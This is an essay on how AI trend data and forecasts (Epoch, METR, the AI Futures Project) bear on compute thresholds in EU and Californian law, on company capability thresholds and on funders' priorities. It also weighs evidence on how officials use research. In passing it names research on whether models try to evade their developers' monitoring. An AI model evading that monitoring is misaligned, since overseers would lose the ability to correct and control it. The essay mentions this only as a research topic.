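A threshold meant to capture the most advanced models should rise along with the largest training runs. But if the aim is to watch every model that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall, because developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute. Bas mentioned both pressures in 2023. Epoch's researchers have estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall 16-fold over the 32 months between the European agreement and enforcement.

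The first aim would raise the threshold from 10^25 to about 7×10^26 by August 2026, and the second would lower it to about 6×10^23. Both figures follow from trend data, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

The Act leans towards the first aim. It defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says it may adjust the threshold to keep singling those models out. But one of the Commission's own examples of systemic risk is a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The release of better models by 2026 wouldn't make a 2024 model with this ability harmless. Society may have adapted by then, as the Commission suggests, for instance through better screening of DNA orders, but someone would have to check whether it had.

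Epoch AI's *Funders* rules out policy recommendations, but gives the example that its analysts might estimate how many developers a threshold affects and point out that keeping its scope limited would require raising it. Raising the threshold would let the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, concentrate on the leading companies. It would also exempt older and smaller models from scrutiny, including some that may still be dangerous. Whether risk goes down overall depends on how overstretched the office's staff are and how dangerous the exempted models are. Counting models can help assess the staff's workload, but not the danger the models pose.

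So far the EU hasn't acted on trend data. France agreed to the Act only after securing regular updates of the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *Member States give green light to political agreement with European Parliament*, and the Commission can change the threshold without going back to the full legislature. Trends researchers have also advised the Commission directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends scheduled reviews and a procedure for adjusting the threshold. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote it. The AI Office then hired Epoch for technical consultations in 2026.

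Even so, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. When the EU amended the Act in July, it delayed many other duties but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

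The Commission therefore had the power, political support and commissioned evidence to revise the threshold. A more precise growth rate probably wouldn't have changed its decision. Bertuzzi says the difficulty is making the law both adaptable and predictable, since companies plan training runs around the rules. A study of how to phase in a new threshold, or of which older models remain dangerous, might have helped the Commission more than another forecast of model counts.

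California gives analysts a more regular chance to use trend data to change a legal threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, so analysts will know whom to send their evidence to and by when.

### Whether compute still tracks danger

Some critics think updating compute thresholds cannot fix them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the thresholds favour one way of building AI over others and may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

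Epoch's own research provides some of the best evidence for this. Its 2023 report summarises a study of techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Several of them improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would have. They typically required less than a tenth of the compute used in the original training, and often less than a hundredth. With gains of that size, a model trained on 3×10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, might perform like one trained on 3×10^25 or more.

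Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it work longer on each problem or make many attempts. Epoch's researchers found that this could substitute for another 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute, though each answer would take 10 to 1,000 times as much computing. The training total includes none of this extra computing, which a well-funded attacker could afford for a single important task.

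Ranking models by training compute can put a more capable model below a less capable one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have got better results by putting more effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller base model.

Defenders reply that a threshold only has to pick out models for closer review, not rank them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute as a way to identify models that may be high-risk and deserve that review. A first filter can be crude as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model and the review removes the false alarms. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were both very probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold would have flagged both, regardless of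 which used more.

This reply is fairly convincing for the largest general-purpose models. Many techniques that improve a small model also improve a large one, so among models released at about the same time, those with much more compute will usually still be more capable. The reply is weaker for the 10^26 threshold, because GPT-5 may not have reached it. In California, training one model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law, but the developer could avoid having to publish a report on a successor that is better but smaller, because reports are required only for new frontier models.

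The reply is weakest for specialised systems. Bas pointed out in 2023 that models for drug discovery carry serious risks even though they need relatively little compute. The American order addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. The EU instead lets the Commission use its judgement to designate a model below the threshold, after considering the model's test results, number of users and access to tools.

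That backstop depends on how well the Commission knows which models exist below 10^25 FLOP, and a database of models could help directly. Suppose Epoch estimates that an undisclosed model took 5×10^25 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 3. The true figure is then between about 1.7×10^25 and 1.5×10^26, so the developer should have notified the EU, but the model could be above or below a 10^26 threshold. If the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 30, the model could be on either side of both thresholds, and the regulator has to ask the developer.

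### Thresholds that measure speed

Developers also set thresholds for themselves, based on what a model can do. Most of these don't need trend data, because evaluators can test the model itself, for example to find out whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. But when the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the threshold has to refer to a rate of progress, which somebody must measure.

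OpenAI wrote such a threshold into its safety framework in 2025. Its highest level for self-improvement included AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at two years of progress in one year, but the doubling must be sustained and AI must cause it.

Anthropic's assessment combines a measurement with a judgement. For the measurement, the company has used an index built in the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its staff plot the scores of successive models over time and compare the recent slope with the earlier one. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, the rate of progress has doubled by this measure.

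The ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary units, but it does depend on a point meaning the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and on the years chosen for comparison. If the normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, then 30 points a year would be a speed-up of 1.5 times rather than 2.

A steeper slope could also come from causes other than AI, such as more chips, better researchers or a lucky idea. Anthropic therefore has to trace where the gains came from and judge how much its own models contributed. Neither a capability index nor the company's separate index of how much research is led by its AI can measure that contribution. Faster coding, for instance, may add little to progress if experiments still have to wait for chips.

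METR's November study shows how much this second step matters. Its central estimates imply that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range for the total speed-up and 2.6 at the high end. Ajeya Cotra reasonably concludes that the models have crossed the threshold, but someone at Anthropic could accept every number in the study and disagree with her.

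The factor of two didn't come from trend data and looks like another round number. But trend data matters more here than in any of the laws, because nobody could tell whether the threshold had been crossed without some measure of the trend. An analyst who found a better way to separate AI's contribution from that of chips and people could change the answer, and so change the date by which Anthropic must have its extra protections in place.

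## Do estimates of AI timelines change priorities?

Lawmakers rarely revise a threshold, but funders and researchers set their priorities every year. Many rely on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Trend data has moved some of the best-known timelines by years. There is much less public evidence that grants or projects changed as a result.

### From a trend line to a date

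The AI Futures Project provides the clearest example of a forecast that uses an Epoch chart. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasters, including Eli Lifland, take the recent rate of software progress (getting more capability from the same amount of training compute) from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

In the version of August 2026, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, and better software adds further points every year. The AI Futures Project put the total at 15 points a year. Epoch AI gets 14 since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If you know how much of the rise came from compute, the rest is software:

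$$\text{software growth} = \frac{\text{ECI points per year}}{\text{points per tenfold increase in compute}} - \text{compute growth}$$

Both growth rates are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in compute raises ECI by 10 points and that developers increase compute by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) each year. An ECI trend of 15 points per year then implies that software gets ten times better each year, while a trend of 14 points implies about eight times.

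Other measurements can give very different rates. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects several, including a gain of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year from an Epoch paper on text prediction. Epoch has also found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance typically falls 40-fold a year. Under simple assumptions about model size and training data, that would mean a 1,600-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, which the compilation treats as far too high.

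A growth rate doesn't give a date until someone decides how capable AI has to be. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's favourite way to predict it uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work. If the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

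$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{needed}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of about 20. That implies a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. But he thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 on average, which would move the date to autumn 2027. The forecast therefore varies by two and a half years depending on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Measuring it properly would probably improve the forecast far more than refining the slope of the ECI.

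The group also extrapolates METR's time horizons and the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but the group admits its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that fitted their existing beliefs.

The forecasts have changed several times in a year, for different reasons.

| Date of revision | Forecast | Change | Main reason |
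|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The model's date for a "superhuman coder" | 3 to 5 years later | Changes to the model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | New time-horizon data and a new model's performance |
| April 2026 | Lifland's median for the Automated Coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Mostly the same |
| November 2026 | Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

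Modelling changes mattered more than new evidence in the December revision, which the AI Futures Project describes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, partly because of a bug and partly because the old model left out the fact that software improvements get harder to find. Fixing this accounted for about two years of the delay.

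New data directly affected the April revision. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 after METR revised its task set and tested new models. But the revision also depended on Kokotajlo's judgement about what the data meant. He lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

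The November update is the largest response to a single piece of trends research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland's explanation that the group was influenced most by METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could do all AI research without people, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

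### What funders and laboratories say they did with the data

A forecast lowers risk only if someone acts on it. Epoch AI's report on 2025 includes ten comments from users of its work. Epoch requested and selected the comments, so they are probably more favourable than the average user's opinion. Several commenters say they cite Epoch often, and one says a report based on Epoch's data informed conversations with senior German policymakers. None of the commenters names a decision that would have gone differently without Epoch's work.

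The most relevant comment on grantmaking is from Luke Muehlhauser, managing director for AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, a major funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He describes timelines as a key crux for its AI grantmaking strategy, meaning that a different estimate could change the strategy, and says that Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for its updated timelines analysis. He doesn't say what the analysis concluded or which grants changed, and outsiders can't tell whether rougher numbers would have led to the same strategy.

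Google DeepMind uses this research for a more technical purpose. Its researchers worked with Epoch on the "Rosetta Stone" method, on which Epoch later based the ECI. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, says the company applies the method to its unreleased models and that the results support many kinds of decision. He adds that colleagues are trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, but he isn't sure the company will use the extended version. Shah is in a position to know, and DeepMind presumably wanted the tool, since it commissioned the work. But he doesn't identify the decisions, which could concern safety tests or which model to develop next.

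The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a more visible effect, later leading Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. The tournament asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, about threats to humanity. Participants expected AI models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they disagreed about AI's impact for reasons that had little to do with progress on those benchmarks.

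The institute says it was told that the tournament helped inspire this call for proposals, and the funder's public write-up cites the tournament. The citation doesn't show how much difference the tournament made, since anyone following AI could see that the old benchmarks were becoming too easy. The call also funded more measurement, so it reduces risk only if the new benchmarks change someone else's decision. The institute says it has also influenced AI companies' safety policies, but that it can't share most of the details.

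### Which choices depend on the date

Whether to fund training, for example, depends on timelines. Suppose a grant can pay for one senior researcher, who is productive immediately, or three trainees, who each need two years to become as productive as the senior. After $T$ years, the senior has done $T$ years of work and the trainees have done $3(T - 2)$. The trainees do more work only if more than three years remain.

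If research is useful only until AI can do it all, Lifland's revision from 2030 to 2027 changes the better choice from trainees to the senior researcher. A revision from 2050 to 2040 would be larger but wouldn't change the choice. The same reasoning applies to research that takes a long time to become useful. Checking whether current models try to evade their developers' monitoring can be useful within months, while a new theory of how to make AI safe might take ten years.

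Timelines also affect when to spend. If a foundation's investments grow 7% a year, waiting a year gives it 7% more to spend. But if there is more than about a 6.5% chance that the opportunity to reduce risk will disappear during that year, it should expect to lose by waiting. A foundation that expects transformative AI within two years should spend quickly, even if that means making some mistakes.

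Many other choices barely depend on timelines. If a technique for detecting deception in AI doesn't work, funding it is a mistake no matter when advanced AI arrives. A company whose models could be stolen today needs better security under any forecast. Some choices that do depend on timelines also allow a mix of approaches. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival. A funder who takes this advice will support both work that pays off soon and work that takes longer, and a new forecast will move some money between them without reversing the strategy.

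There is also a practical reason to react slowly, which is that a revision can be reversed within a year or so. In November 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus celebrated Kokotajlo's move to longer timelines in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. A year later Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A funder who opened a training programme after the first revision and closed it after the second would have spent money setting it up and got very little from it.

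### The argument that forecasting wastes effort

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. A critic of the prize argued that AI forecasting was a poor use of additional effort, because forecasters compare existing ideas and making AI safe requires new ones. The critic added that someone could predict every detail of an AI catastrophe without doing anything to prevent it.

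The critic drew an analogy with Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If researchers spend 5% of their time choosing projects and forecasts let them choose twice as quickly, they do only about 2.6% more work. The critic also suspected that forecasting reaches diminishing returns sooner than technical research does, and that the choice between safety projects depends more on whether the projects could work than on when AI arrives. On this view, a large prize could do harm by drawing people away from work they already thought was more important.

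The analogy leaves out the fact that choosing what to work on takes little time but determines the value of everything that follows. If a forecast leads a funder to move its whole budget to work that is 20% more useful, the gain is 20%, however little time the choice took. Someone made a similar point in reply to the critic, saying that the Future Fund might have moved almost all its money to AI if it had come to think a catastrophe was very likely. The participants ended up agreeing that the details of each case probably matter more than the general arguments.

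I would put more weight on diminishing returns, but they depend on the kind of work. Another essay that reweighs familiar arguments about timelines probably changes very little. METR's researchers, by contrast, spent 11 weeks collecting evidence that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, and Lifland's median moved by about three years. It's too early to know whether those weeks would have done more good in technical safety research, because that depends on what funders, companies and governments now do differently.

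### How earlier forecasts have fared

Funders also need to know whether they can trust timeline forecasts. The oldest forecasts compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions have held up well compared with what most people believed at the time. That may be right, but the remaining dates haven't arrived, and the group is judging the predictions against its own forecast, which gives similar dates.

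More elaborate models haven't obviously done better. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson predicted 2040. Compute and software have improved faster than he assumed, and with the newer figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Trend data corrected the model's inputs, but nobody knows yet whether the new dates are more accurate.

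Forecasts of the next few years are easier to grade. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario was about right on the gap between Chinese and American models, but it wrongly had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Its largest numerical error was on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters graded themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

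METR's study then suggested that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, and according to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts and superforecasters often underestimate progress on benchmarks, but it considers their record on adoption and social effects less clear.

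Adjusting forecasts out of caution hasn't reliably improved them. In 2025 Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he set his personal median at 2030 because the model might contain unknown mistakes. That December he said he was glad he had. Less than a year later, he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, which makes the model's original date look closer to right than his adjusted one. He could change his mind again, and until one of these milestones arrives or fails to arrive when predicted, forecasters are mostly judging old forecasts by newer ones.

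### Whether shared data brings agreement

Forecasters still give very different dates, and the wording of the question accounts for some of the spread. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. Their median date for the automation of all human occupations was 2116, although machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job. The answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year the milestone would reach a given probability.

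The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November its forecasters gave this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their forecasts probably differ from the academics' partly because AI has progressed for three years since the survey, and partly because the survey's definition is broader, covering every task and not just cognitive ones. But new data can't explain a 69-year gap between two answers in the same survey.

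In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether evidence would bring forecasters closer together. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the specialists' rose only to 20.5%. Imagining success on day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it.

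The groups still disagreed widely about how faster AI progress would affect the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme outcomes, including a large jump in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists gave each outcome a median chance above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each one less than 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times faster didn't close the gap. The superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the damage. The survey had only 18 participants, all reacting to imaginary results, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to real ones. But it suggests that better data on AI capabilities could resolve disagreements about the speed of progress while doing little to resolve those about its danger.

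Some of the current disagreement about speed comes from missing data. Naam says that between June and October, the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Anthropic hasn't published data in comparable detail, so nobody outside the company can check whether progress there is different. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought METR's heavily redacted report was missing too much. It also quotes Cotra, who is very worried about what METR found, but who also asks for far more concrete evidence. If Anthropic released records of real research tasks, with the time each one took and how often people had to step in, both sides would have specific evidence to argue about.

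Other disagreements persist even among people with the same data. Kokotajlo and Lifland build their model together, yet in April their medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said their view was between the two, then looked more carefully and found it was close to Lifland's on both main milestones. If careful forecasters' views can shift that easily after a little more thought, a funder shouldn't make a decision that depends on whether the date is 2028 or 2030.

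## How often does this evidence change a decision?

The funder Coefficient Giving, which treats timelines as a crux for its AI grants, closed its separate forecasting fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Soon after the closure, a successful forecaster argued that funders should stop paying for forecasting altogether because it hardly ever improves a decision.

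### The argument for stopping

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports almost no cases in which somebody made a forecast and then made a demonstrably better decision about anything important. Its author estimates that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For that much money he expects results as visible as those of other causes, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

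His explanation is that forecasters have a tool and look for problems to use it on, much as blockchain enthusiasts did. He notes that most of the money went to platforms and software, and thinks funders would have spent it on teams working on important questions if forecasts were so useful. He accepts that a long shot may have been worth trying, but says funders have to drop long shots that fail. He also suspects that people keep forecasting because they enjoy it. Someone who moves a market's estimate from 57% to 53% may feel they have improved the world's knowledge when they have mostly played a game.

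Commenters disagreed about how much is spent on AI-related forecasting. One estimated perhaps $10 million a year, and reached that figure only by including METR and *AI 2027*. Another said that Coefficient Giving's fund alone had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The definition of forecasting affects both costs and benefits, since a critic who counts METR's spending also has to count whatever METR has achieved. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge, but knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

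The author later said that he mainly meant prediction markets and judgmental forecasting, so his verdict doesn't directly cover Epoch. Some of his points don't apply to trend data. For example, he says that asking three smart people would be more useful than polling a crowd. That may be true of many forecasts, but a regulator can't learn how many models have passed 10^25 FLOP this way unless somebody has counted them.

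The complaint about tools in search of problems is partly right. Epoch's volunteers started their list of models before any of the AI laws with compute thresholds existed, so they can't have designed it for those laws. But a dataset is easier to reuse than a forecast, which covers only one question, such as how likely something is to happen by 2030. Epoch's researchers could use their existing list to check which models an American threshold covered.

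Research on AI trends should be judged by its results. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, and a donor can fairly ask which decisions that money improved. Researchers should also be wary of judging the work by how satisfying it is, because narrowing the uncertainty in a training compute estimate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 is satisfying whether or not it affects anyone's decision.

### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

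The institute's chief executive, who founded it with Philip Tetlock and others, replied in the comments that much of its influence, including its influence on AI companies' safety policies, was confidential. He said its staff had also advised senior American national-security officials. He gave more detail about two cases. The institute's tournament had partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks. Senior national-security officials had also taken an interest in results from ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI models forecast, which suggested that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters within about a year. He didn't say what, if anything, the officials did next.

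He also listed citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND studies and newspapers. He thinks the right comparison is with public-good research, such as Epoch's data or the statistics site Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread too thinly to trace. Governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on understanding the subject better. If the total were $5 billion, a $20 million research programme would pay for itself by making the rest 0.4% more effective.

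He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him with their accuracy on AI capabilities. He also acknowledged that the institute still struggled to fit its forecasts to decision-makers' needs, and that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He was uncertain whether the research would have enough impact in future.

The critic was not persuaded. He noted that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. He argued that diffuse benefits are no reason to fund forecasting over anything else with diffuse benefits. He also distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large amount of money, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. This objection applies to the 0.4% above, since nobody could observe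 whether AI policy had become 0.4% more effective.

Others questioned whether the influence was good. One commenter thought that AI companies' safety policies were poor and would have been the same without the institute. They also worried that superforecasters might have made the policies weaker, since those in the institute's tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The chief executive replied that the work with companies had mostly been about biological and hacking risks, on which superforecasters and specialists broadly agree.

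A researcher who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists suggested a way to make progress. Large organisations tend to use forecasts only in particular areas of work, so an evaluator could identify those areas, add up their budgets and ask how far the forecasts moved each one:

$$\text{money moved} = \text{total budget} \times \text{share that forecasts inform} \times \text{fraction of that share they redirect}$$

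If a foundation spends $500 million a year, consults forecasts for 4% of it and redirects a tenth of that 4%, it has moved $2 million. An auditor could check the total spending and the share for which the foundation consulted forecasts, but these figures don't show whether the $2 million does more good after it is moved.

The institute says it has shown its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to judge how valuable the cases are. Coefficient Giving, one of those funders, has presumably seen more of the evidence than any outsider. It closed its forecasting fund but continued to make some of the grants. That decision isn't clear evidence for either side.

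### What happens to a number inside a ministry

In *why forecasting fails decision makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, draws on his time leading the British Treasury team responsible for its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He says that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so a forecaster who gives them a precise probability is answering a question they haven't asked. He adds that if a paper for a minister includes a percentage, a senior official or the minister's private office may well send it back as too technical, and that some ministers he worked with couldn't read a graph properly.

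He asked dozens of policy officials about the large forecasting reports that philanthropists had funded. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others hadn't heard of the platforms that produced them. He thinks numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Two officials may both call something "likely" and discover that they are 40 percentage points apart only when they write down probabilities.

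His consultancy sells workshops that teach this, and he complains that funders preferred research and platforms to his kind of work, so he isn't neutral. But the obstacles he describes would also limit the usefulness of a chart of training compute. An official who doesn't know which AI risk to work on will get little from a more accurate growth rate.

### Being read and being used

People who study how research is used distinguish three kinds of use. Instrumental use changes a specific decision, as when a regulator hires ten more inspectors after seeing a forecast of how many models a rule will cover. Conceptual use changes how someone thinks, and it is slower. An official who reads such forecasts for several years may come to expect that any new AI ability will soon be cheap, and this may affect many later decisions without anyone remembering the source. Symbolic use defends a decision that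 has already been made, as when a minister who has made up his mind looks for a statistic to support it.

A good way to tell whether a statistic influenced a decision is to ask whether a very different number would have changed it. The European Commission supports its 10^25 threshold with a cost study published after negotiators had agreed on the figure. If the study had found costs half as high, the threshold would still be 10^25. Such symbolic use of evidence, to support a decision already made, can do some good, for instance by helping a sensible rule survive an attack, but the same statistic could help a bad rule survive.

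Trend data probably matters most through conceptual use, which is also the easiest kind of use to exaggerate. A chart that thousands of people have seen could have contributed to almost any later decision about AI. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Epoch AI that he had turned its statistics into a giant set of flashcards to keep the right numbers in his head. Knowing those numbers must affect his judgement somehow, but even he might be unable to name a choice of project that they changed.

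Epoch's headline figures for 2025 don't separate these uses. Its staff counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports, twice as many as in 2024, and 987,000 active website users, 4.3 times as many. The year's spending comes to about $5 per user, but a student who glances at one chart counts as much in that figure as an official who rewrites a rule because of it. All the benefit might come from 20 of those users, or none of them might have produced any.

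Growth in these figures isn't good evidence of growing influence on decisions either. Public interest in AI rose during 2025, and Epoch put out ten times as many newsletter issues as in the year before. Both would have brought in more readers even if the number who changed a decision stayed the same. The mentions also include research used in other research. One of the four that Epoch highlighted is a forecast supporting *AI 2027*, and eight of the ten people quoted in its impact survey work at research groups or policy institutes. Those readers may pass the data on to someone with power, but that adds another step between the data and a decision.

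The 13 commissioned projects and consultations that Epoch reports for the year are more informative than its web traffic, because each client was willing to pay for an answer. But their motives vary. An energy research body that commissions a study of AI's power demand probably wants it for planning, whereas xAI, which commissioned an evaluation of its Grok 4 model's mathematical ability, may have wanted publicity. Epoch could ask every client a year later what it did with the work, much as economists have done with American cities.

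### Experiments on officials

The best evidence on whether research changes decisions comes from outside AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. The larger one included 1,818 mayors due to attend a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. A local instructor explained that rigorous studies had found the letters effective at getting people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it was sending reminders.

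In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that probability by 10 percentage points, a large effect for 45 minutes of a mayor's time. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, inviting 100 mayors led about four more municipalities to send reminders (0.379 × 10 = 3.8).

Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so the effect they found is probably near the largest a briefing can have. They also can't rule out that the mayors would have responded just as well to a recommendation with no research behind it, since some may only have learned from the briefing that reminder letters existed.

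The other experiment measured beliefs. Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials to predict how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates towards the study's result, but about a quarter didn't change theirs.

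They paid some attention to the size of the study, but not nearly enough. In the standard statistical model, the weight $w$ that a reader gives a study, relative to the weight on what she already believed, should satisfy

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\text{variance of her prior belief}}{\text{variance of the study's estimate}}$$

A study's variance is inversely proportional to its sample size. One of the American studies was 38 times as large as another, so this ratio should have been 38 times as high for the larger study. Among the Brazilian officials, it was only 5.4 times as high. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both.

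Officials at international organisations also take too little account of uncertainty. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show the results of impact evaluations to policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Before seeing any results, the policymakers were the most optimistic about the programmes and the most certain, although they said they knew less about them. The experiment found evidence that people respond more to good news than to bad and that they neglect uncertainty, the two biases it was designed to test (Vivalt, *Variance neglect*). Hjort and colleagues looked for a stronger response to good news among the Brazilian officials and didn't find it, so only the neglect of uncertainty appears in both studies.

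This matters for trend data because much of it has wide margins of error. Epoch labels some estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 30, and METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up at Anthropic. If AI officials read evidence the way these officials did, many will remember "twice as fast" and forget the range. However, both experiments on beliefs measured only what people think, and an official who has changed her mind may still not act.

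*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examined whether city departments adopted changes they had tested. Between 2015 and 2019, a team of behavioural scientists helped 67 departments in 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of small changes to official letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid fines. Starting in 2021, the economists contacted every department to ask whether it had kept using the new version, so they could count the changes that were not adopted as well as those that were.

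The cities had adopted the change in 27% of cases. The results of the trials barely affected the decision:

| Trial | Share that the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The change seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| It seemed to help, but the result was not statistically significant | 25% |
| It helped, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| The city was already sending a similar letter or email | 67% |
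| The team had created a new letter or email for the trial | 12% |

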